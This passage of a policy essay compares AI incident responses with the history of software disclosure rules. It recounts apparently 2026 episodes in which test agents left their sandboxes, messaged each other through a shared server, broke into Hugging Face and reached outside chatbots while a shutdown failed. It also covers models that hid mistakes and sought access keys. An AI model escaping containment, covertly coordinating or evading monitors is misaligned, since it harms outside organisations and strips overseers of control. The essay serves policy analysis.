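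A framework that remains in force can still shape decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model whose abilities reach the level the company calls Critical needs safeguards during development, even if no one plans to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached that level in cyberattacks, and it applied stricter monitoring to the model's use of tools. Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary and pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

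### The EU AI Act and California's SB 53

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, set no duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Legislators added these duties during the negotiations. The developers of the most powerful models have to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, according to TensorFeed, an AI news site. Exactly a year earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener.

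| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 21 April 2021 | January 2025 |
| Became law | 1 August 2024 | 29 September 2025 |
| Duties begin | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| From proposal to duties | 4 years 3 months | About 1 year |
| From ChatGPT to duties | 2 years 8 months | 3 years 1 month |

California looks four times as fast as the EU when measured from the proposal, but it took five months longer when measured from ChatGPT's release. European legislators were already considering a bill when ChatGPT came out and could add to it. California's lawmakers had to start from scratch, and their first bill, SB 1047, failed. California took almost 23 months counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024. The EU's duties also had little force at first, since the Act gave the Commission no power to fine the developers of these models until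 August 2026.

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Commission's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets deadlines in days.

| Rule | Kind of event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
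| EU Code of Practice | Serious security breach, such as theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm | 15 days |

SB 53's shortest deadline matches the one in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable but lets the company decide what to promise. A developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to match both SB 53 and the EU's code, and keeps it separate from its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices the law does not require. OpenAI can therefore change its voluntary practices without changing the document regulators will read.

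### The Hugging Face incident

None of these rules was written with the events of 2026 in mind. That summer OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each model ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no internet access. Many copies ran at the same time as separate agents that were not supposed to communicate. The agents left one another messages on a shared server that supplied software packages, and they also used it to reach the internet. Some then looked for answers to the exercises on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

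OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message on the shared server |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices the messages and the internet access |
| 4 July | The agents' activity makes the server fail |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation |
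| 8 July | OpenAI rebuilds the server, and the agents regain internet access |
| 11 and 12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

OpenAI told the public the day after it connected its agents to the break-in, but the delay inside the company was longer. Eight weeks passed between the agents' first internet access and the disclosure, and for most of that time one team knew something that the people who led the July investigation did not. They closed one known route and rebuilt the server without realising that the agents had been using it to talk to each other. A similar failure of communication led to the founding of CERT/CC in 1988, but at OpenAI both groups worked for the same company.

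It is also unclear whether either law covered the incident. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so it is arguable whether OpenAI had to report the incident. The AI Act does not apply to research on a model before its release, and an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied private data from Hugging Face, which makes the position under European law less clear. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models used inside the company only "in some cases", where the risk comes from the models getting round oversight.

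Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic also disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during security tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models had not technically escaped, because someone had accidentally given them internet access. That distinction made little difference to the organisations whose systems they entered.

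### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

On 20 July, the day before it disclosed its role in the break-in, OpenAI described a different problem with a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused staff access after the model behaved in ways that its tests had missed, then restored limited access with new safeguards. The model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

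After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its strongest models could run code or reach the internet through tools, then let them resume one by one. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it planned to release. It announced these measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

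OpenAI also announced new monitoring rules in the same post. It already had automated monitors that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but had not used them on the tests that led to the break-in. It now required them for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor raised its most serious alert, staff were expected to stop the run unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

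The rule got its first public test 33 days later. On 20 September a research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and sent a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch* (2026) reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The new monitor had worked, and the failure came in the response to its alarm, which the August rule had left to people and the automatic shutdown.

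OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The public announcement that work had resumed came on Friday 23 October, three weeks after the pause ended (KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*).

| OpenAI's step | Date in 2026 | Days after the 21 July disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Announces the training pause and monitoring rules | 18 August | 28 |
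| Sets deadlines for disclosing incidents | 16 September | 57 |
| Begins the second pause | 20 September | 61 |
| Publishes guidelines for safety cases | 28 September | 69 |
| Publishes rules for each stage of a model's life | 18 November | 120 |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

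The November rules, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, divide a model's life into research, staff use and public release, with a safety review before each move. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring during research because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Training runs have no internet connection, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models look for ways out. Once staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, so isolation no longer helps much and the model's own behaviour matters more.

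The rules also deal with the shutdown that failed in September. A central system called Control Room can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It acts on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include a way to stop a program. If Control Room fails, the output stops too. This is the most concrete change in OpenAI's record, and it came 59 days after the failed shutdown.

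Disclosure of incidents changed more slowly. In mid-September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on cases in which models had hidden mistakes, searched for other people's access keys and uploaded files without permission. The earliest dated from October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI made it public. OpenAI also waited until September to tell the authorities about another breach, of an Australian government website, that happened in June.

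Under the new procedure, any employee can propose an incident for disclosure. If the case is ready, OpenAI will publish it within six business days, or twelve if it needs a small investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve outside parties, have no fixed deadline, although outsiders most need to know about them. The procedure also does not say how long OpenAI may take to classify a case. Still, no law required OpenAI to publish most of these incidents. Kai Chen, who leads research on the company's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards".

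### Would ordinary security have been enough?

According to Fried and Sabin, many security specialists thought basic precautions would have prevented a lot of these incidents. CPO Magazine suggested that lax monitoring and security alarmed the public as much as the models' capabilities did.

OpenAI's own account gives the critics a good deal of support. The supposedly isolated machines all had access to one server that could reach the internet. The company later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. When it repeated the tests with the instructions and controls it gives customers' models, attempts to compromise its systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The September failure came from what The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) calls a configuration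 error, and so did Anthropic's incidents. System administrators have made and corrected such errors for decades.

The critics' case is weaker on how the incident began. The agents used several flaws that nobody knew about, so no patch existed, and after OpenAI rebuilt the server the agents got back on the internet the same day. They also kept trying long after a human tester would have given up. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those made up 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed in their messages. Conventional security has no rule for a tester that breaks into another company because its assignment is impossible. OpenAI is now training models to stop and say when a task is impossible. Chen blamed both weak controls and models that had advanced faster than expected.

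To the extent the critics are right, OpenAI's 28 days look less impressive, because much of what it introduced in August was established practice that it could have adopted before the tests began.

### Letters, proposals and bills

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development when necessary. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace so that safeguards could catch up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. Subscribers to the companies' chatbots then sued, alleging an illegal agreement between competitors. The companies now face a legal risk if they slow down together without a law that allows it.

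In November Amodei proposed such legislation. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place independent evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training runs. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is about as long as a traditional disclosure window and serves a similar purpose, giving people time to find problems before a new capability is used. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

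OpenAI also wants mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and until Congress acts it is backing four California bills, on subjects such as standards for AI auditors and safeguards against biological threats. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to adopt the safeguards that people already agree on and strengthen them as they learn. OpenAI changed its own rules in much that way between August and November. A legislature would find it harder to move that fast, and companies that have just had serious failures have an obvious interest in how the first version of the rules is worded.

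Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the orders of the Secretary of Homeland Security. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft was dated 13 July, before anyone outside the companies knew of the break-in, so the two-day gap shows how soon the bill was announced, not how quickly it was written.

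The draft's reporting duty is dated. Developers would have to report events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control, but only if they happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face incident happened during a structured test, so the bill would not have required OpenAI to report it, although the bill cites the incident as a reason for action. An amendment could easily fix this, but the sponsors have little time. Neither this bill nor a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI had become law by early December. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

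## What set the speed, and how far the comparison carries over to AI

The time from a shock to a first rule has ranged from 15 days to almost seven years. The table lists the main episodes and measures each step from the date in the second column.

| Shock | Date | First rule | General adoption | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | 2 November 1988 | 34 days | About 2 years, within the US government | None |
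| Bugtraq opens | 5 November 1993 | 6 years 11 months | Never, for 45 days | None |
| Code Red | 19 July 2001 | 2 years | About 4½ years | 20 years, in China |
| Blaster | 11 August 2003 | 59 days | One company | None |
| Google calls for deadlines | 20 July 2010 | 15 days | About 9½ years | None |
| Heartbleed | 7 April 2014 | 21 days | One government | 5 years 8 months |
| CVE requests go unanswered | February 2015 | 21 months | One programme | None |
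| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 187 days | One government | 2 years 7 months for US agencies, 9 years 4 months for companies in the EU |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Under 10 months | Just over 2 years | 2 years 8 months |
| NVD enrichment nearly stops | February 2024 | 26 months | One agency | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 2 months for patching, 7 for disclosure | Not yet | 2 months, US agencies only |
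| OpenAI admits the Hugging Face break-in | 21 July 2026 | 28 days | Not yet | None yet |

Some of these entries are weaker evidence than they appear. There was no attack when Bugtraq opened or when Google proposed deadlines, but both made the existing practice look inadequate. The 21 days after Heartbleed overstate how quickly the White House changed its rules, because it mostly published a policy it already had. The date for general adoption after Code Red comes from three students' judgement.

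The first rules still fall into two groups. Eight came within ten months, and the other four took 21 months or more. General adoption always took at least about two years. Laws binding private companies took at least two years and eight months, and the EU was that fast only because its legislators were already working on the AI Act when ChatGPT came out.

### Five explanations for the speed

A body that can decide for itself can move quickly, but it also needs a reason to. All eight quick rules came from such bodies, including a research agency, a company and the White House. The coalition of companies behind the 2003 disclosure guidelines had to agree among themselves and took two years. But CERT/CC's 45-day rule took almost seven years, even though nobody else had to approve it. NIST took 26 months to stop enriching every record, although no law required it to continue.

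Visible harm often gives institutions a reason to change their rules. The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing events" for disasters that are sudden, fairly rare and harmful, and that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. They draw attention to a neglected problem and give people who already wanted change a chance to push for it. The Morris worm, WannaCry and the Hugging Face break-in fit this description well. The slow patching of the 1990s fits it badly, which helps explain CERT/CC's delay. Slammer did visible damage, but researchers kept publishing exploits as before. Conversely, the Zero Day Initiative and the companies that wrote the first AI safety frameworks acted quickly without a disaster.

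An existing text can also save months, though drafting was seldom the slowest step. The White House's statement after Heartbleed and much of what Microsoft announced after Blaster rested on earlier work. But Christey and Wysopal had a complete draft on disclosure in February 2002, and ISO published its standard twelve years later. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act had their draft before OpenAI disclosed the break-in and introduced it within two days, but Congress has not passed it.

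Money mattered less for starting a rule than for keeping it going. CERT/CC answered its first calls with four part-time staff. CVE's 2015 backlog, however, followed deep funding cuts, and its output recovered after the money came back and MITRE brought in more organisations. Funding doesn't explain everything, because NIST enriched a record number of flaws in 2025 and still had to abandon its promise.

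The last explanation is that a rule goes through more easily when the people it binds have had a say. The Wassenaar governments agreed on their definition of "intrusion software" before most researchers had heard of it, and took four years to fix it. Project Zero consulted the vendors it reports to most often before it shortened its deadline in November 2026. Silvanovich records worries that an abrupt change would make unfixed flaws public while vendors were still improving their procedures, that vendors might fix the flaws Project Zero reported ahead of more dangerous ones that came without a deadline, and that companies unable to meet the new date might stop trying. Project Zero therefore decided to go from 90 days to 60 and then to 30, with the last step coming 21 months after the shock. Consultation probably improved the rule but certainly delayed it. It also doesn't guarantee success,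 since Christey and Wysopal consulted every camp and still had to withdraw their draft. By contrast, Google set its 90-day deadline in 2014 without needing any vendor's agreement, and other researchers copied it.

Most of the quick changes also placed little burden on the organizations that made them. That was true of CERT/CC's founding, Microsoft's monthly patches and the safety frameworks of 2023, while the Zero Day Initiative's deadline put the burden on vendors. CERT/CC's 45-day rule and NIST's retreat came slowly and placed more burden on the bodies that adopted them. OpenAI is the clearest exception. Within 28 days it had delayed its own training and accepted a large bill for monitoring. But it had also just admitted that its models had broken into another company, so doing nothing would have hurt it too.

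### How a rule spreads, and why laws come last

None of this explains why general adoption takes years even when the first rule takes weeks. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) offers an account based on relations between states. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and describes how norms develop in three stages. First, a few "norm entrepreneurs" try to persuade others that something must change. If they win over a critical mass, the norm passes a tipping point and spreads widely in a "cascade". Finally, people take the norm for granted. Women's suffrage began as a domestic demand in a handful of countries and followed this path.

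Different kinds of people have promoted new disclosure norms, among them Rain Forest Puppy, Scott Culp of Microsoft and the Google engineers who wanted deadlines. Culp's norm against publishing exploits never became widely accepted, but Google's 90-day wait did after roughly six years.

Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest testing whether a norm exists by looking at how people justify breaking it. They point out that the United States felt it had to explain why it still used land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against them. Anthropic likewise felt it had to justify dropping its promise to pause. The embargo passes this test too. Chainguard's chief executive felt he had to justify releasing the PHP fix early, and the researchers who now publish flaws without notice also give a reason. If those researchers stop feeling they need to give one,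 the norm of telling the vendor first will be in real trouble.

The theory gives the order of the stages but not their length, so it cannot predict when, or whether, a 30-day window will become normal. Wide acceptance also does not show that a norm is good. Finnemore and Sikkink note that every norm looks good to the people promoting it.

Laws come later still. Gary Marchant, a law professor, calls this the pacing problem, meaning that technology develops faster than the laws and regulators meant to oversee it. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* applies the idea to AI, contrasting rules that take years with systems that change within months, and predicts that the EU will find its AI Act difficult to amend. The record supports this view of legislation, but first rules have not become slower. DARPA needed 34 days in 1988 and OpenAI needed 28 in 2026, though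 more can now happen in that time.

### A 30-day window, nine months late

Anthropic's new disclosure window gives a rough measure of how long defenders can keep a head start. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Their head start would last until people outside the programme had an equally strong model, which was bound to happen once a comparable open-weight model appeared. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters so that anyone can download and run it.

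On 16 October, Lee and Barry (2026) estimated for the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models on cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the estimate. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch's index of cybersecurity ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April. Mythos Preview scored 165, also in April. Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

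The calculation takes three steps.

1. Mythos Preview came out in April 2026. Adding six to seven months gives October or November 2026 as the time to expect an open-weight equal.
2. Anthropic's 30-day window for serious flaws takes effect on 1 January 2027, about nine months after Mythos Preview.
3. The rule therefore arrives two to three months after the tool it was meant to anticipate.

In practice the change arrives later, because the earliest deadline under the new rule is 31 January. Anthropic lets reports already in progress keep their old deadlines, so a serious flaw it reports on 31 December can stay unpublished until 31 March, two months longer than one it reports the next day. Project Zero's 30-day window starts in January 2028, after a wait of about three times the open-weight lag.

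Other estimates of the lag give different dates but the same result. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests that found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. Lyptus Research puts the gap at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. The gap is smaller for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for early 2026, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives 93 days as measured on 3 December.

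| Estimate | Ability | Lag | An open-weight equal of Mythos Preview would be due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 93 days | July 2026 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months | August 2026 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 |
| Lyptus Research | Cybersecurity | 5.7 months | September or October 2026 |
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | October or November 2026 |

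It is debatable whether an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview has arrived. GLM-5.3 was five points short of it on Epoch's index in October. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, had written on 29 September that comparable models "have now arrived". They were assessing a competitor's product, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model for cyber work. The best open-weight model in AISI's tests, released in June, matched only closed models that had come out by February, and AISI does not assume that open-weight developers will reproduce Mythos Preview's jump as quickly.

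A late rule can still protect people from the flaws that only the newest closed models can find. In October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171, eleven points above GLM-5.3. If the lag holds, open-weight models will reach that level in about April or May 2027. Suppose a researcher uses one of the closed models to find a flaw that weaker models can't, and reports it on 1 January. A 30-day window ends on 31 January and a 90-day window on 1 April. Either way, the details would come out before anyone could download a model able to find the flaw, and the shorter window leaves a wider margin. Users of rival closed models might still find it, though the companies running those models can watch for misuse and close accounts.

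Keeping a flaw secret gives much less protection if a model like Mythos Preview could find it. By January, people with a downloadable model may have spent two or three months searching for such flaws. The disclosure window still gives the vendor time to write a patch and a reason to hurry, but the vendor can no longer assume that nobody else knows about the flaw. On this view, Anthropic's 45-day allowance for less serious flaws makes sense only as a way to ration maintainers' time. Silvanovich points out that a flaw's severity affects the damage it can do but not the chance that an attacker will find it.

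No disclosure window covers the days between a fix and its installation. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published in their code but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, that required only one click from the victim. A vendor can meet a 30-day deadline and still leave its users open to such attacks, so the time it takes to ship a fix may now matter more than the time it gets to write one.

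### Where the comparison with software flaws is weak

This comparison treats AI hazards like software flaws. People in the field have borrowed from software security since at least 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, found that OpenAI's critics also borrowed from software security. Two students who published their own copy of GPT-2 argued that attackers could easily do the same, and one pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

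Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had relied too readily on comparisons with other fields. In their framework, publishing information about a danger helps attackers less if they would have learned it anyway or could not use it. It helps defenders more if a good remedy exists and is easy to distribute. Disclosure tends to help defenders in software, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it can reach users automatically. Remedies are often harder to find or apply in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key. There is still no vaccine against HIV, and an airport cannot block every path a drone might take.

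The objection that AI problems are harder to fix than software flaws is strong. A developer can retrain a model that gives dangerous advice but can't be sure the fault is gone, and nobody can patch a population against a new virus. But the contrast with software is less sharp than it looked in 2020, because software fixes can also be slow. Slammer's victims had not installed a patch that had been available for six months, and PHP's maintainers needed 71 days to write theirs. If the history of disclosure is a guide to problems that have good remedies, it probably shows the best outcome we could expect for AI.

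The developer of a closed model can add safeguards later, ban a user or withdraw the model. AISI points out that these options disappear for good once a model's weights are public, since anyone can copy the model and strip out its safeguards. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The precedent in software is published exploit code, not the patch. David Litchfield could not take back the code that Slammer's author copied, and could only decide whether to publish the next exploit. For open-weight models, the rules that matter are therefore those that apply before release, and disclosure rules mostly apply afterwards.

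AI has only a few leading developers, while thousands of companies write software, so agreement should be easier in AI. Sixteen companies at Seoul promised safety frameworks in one day, whereas Christey and Wysopal could not bring researchers and vendors together in a year. But having so few developers also causes an antitrust problem. Software vendors that agree on a date to announce a flaw still compete on everything else, whereas leading AI companies that agree to slow down limit what each of them sells, and their customers have already sued.

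Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The upper end is nearly as long as the 93-day lead that Raschka measured. A company that waited 90 days could lose nearly all of that lead to the best downloadable model, so it has reason to agree only if its followers must wait too.

The next shock may also arrive before institutions have dealt with the last one. Lyptus Research measures the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete by how long a person would need to do them. It estimates that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder. At that rate, it would triple in the nine months before Anthropic's new window takes effect and grow about thirteenfold in the 21 months before Project Zero reaches 30 days. The estimate uses only 291 tasks, and the trend could change.

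But overlapping shocks are not new, and they don't always slow institutions down. Blaster struck 198 days after Slammer, and the second worm seems to have sped up Microsoft's response to both. In 2026, the Hugging Face break-in and the PHP leak came before anyone had shortened a disclosure window because of Mythos Preview.

Finally, the table is a selected sample, because people remember the shocks that led to a rule. In May 1998 seven members of the L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the Internet in about 30 minutes. Lackey (2026) recalls in *The Dream of the 1990s Is Alive Again in Cybersecurity* that this did not surprise specialists at the time. The next important disclosure rule came more than two years later and did not mention the testimony. Lackey also lists serious flaws found in 2002 in Apache, OpenSSH, OpenSSL and BIND, which much of the Internet ran on,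 and no well-known rule traces back to any of them. A complete list would contain many rows with no rule, so institutions responded more slowly than the table suggests. The rows for 2026 contain only the steps that have already happened, and the slow ones are still to come.

### Three readings of the record

Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, expect governments to find it harder to improvise responses to later AI shocks. They argue that Mythos was fairly easy to handle because the companies that control important software could use the model privately to find and fix flaws, and may have needed only a few weeks. Vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and systems for spotting new diseases take far longer. Open-weight models cannot be recalled once released, and neither can advanced chips once exported.

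They also describe how Washington improvised. In early June the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model. By the end of the month it had lifted both restrictions. This was very fast by the table's measure. The episode also supports their complaint that policymakers without prepared options are likely to overreact or do nothing. A president can impose a ban alone, just as Ballmer could move patches to a Tuesday, and can lift it just as easily.

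They propose preparing now, with more technical staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and ready-made tests for open-weight models, because they think Congress is unlikely to pass a major AI law in 2026. The history only partly supports this. A draft written in advance helps if it fits the event, but the AI Kill Switch Act would have exempted the incident its sponsors cited.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more relaxed. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes AI as a "normal technology", like electricity, whose effects will take decades to spread because people and organisations have to change their habits first. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity had done little for measured productivity, and the gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around it. AI spreads even more slowly in dangerous uses,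 partly because of regulation. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases in hospitals after doing well in its maker's own tests, and failures like that make buyers careful. When something does go wrong, Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulators to respond as they did after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new limits, including circuit breakers that halt trading.

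Some of the 2026 evidence fits this view. Known attacks have grown much more slowly than the number of published flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) looked back on a run of critical flaws, including in PHP, that people were calling "Black October", and saw the strain on emergency teams as a sign that the system was working.

But the argument depends on who has to adopt the technology before it can do harm. A hospital can test a diagnostic tool for years before relying on it, but if its website runs on PHP, it is exposed to a stranger's AI model whether or not it uses AI itself, and the stranger needs no regulator's approval. Kapoor and Narayanan also locate the risks mainly in the use of AI products, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Their account of slow adoption is convincing for the benefits of AI and for accidents with products,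 but much less reassuring about attackers.

Others expect AI to make institutions faster. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that AI could help build the defences that its spread makes necessary. Anthropic says 30 days may be enough, partly because models can help write fixes. Lackey, writing for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicts a return of the worms of the early 2000s but also expects companies to install patches many times faster, because the risk of waiting will outweigh the risk that an update breaks something. The reasoning is sound, although investors hope to sell the tools for this. Project Zero has already rewritten its rule so that software can apply it.

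Automation will probably help most with reading, sorting, drafting and installing, the tasks that overwhelmed CVE and NVD. Some of the longest delays had other causes, such as CERT/CC's reluctance to offend vendors and the PHP developers' disagreement over repairs. A model can lay out the options in minutes, but the people affected still have to settle who bears the burden.

*Be a good AI ancestor* (Help Net Security, 2026), by Lisa Thee of the Global Council for Responsible AI, argues that cybersecurity's methods carry over to AI. She describes how competing technology companies worked with charities and police forces to trace abused children from images online, and cut part of the process from about 30 days to about 24 hours. She credits the improvement to shared expertise, a clear objective and proper legal authority, though this is one participant's account of her own project.
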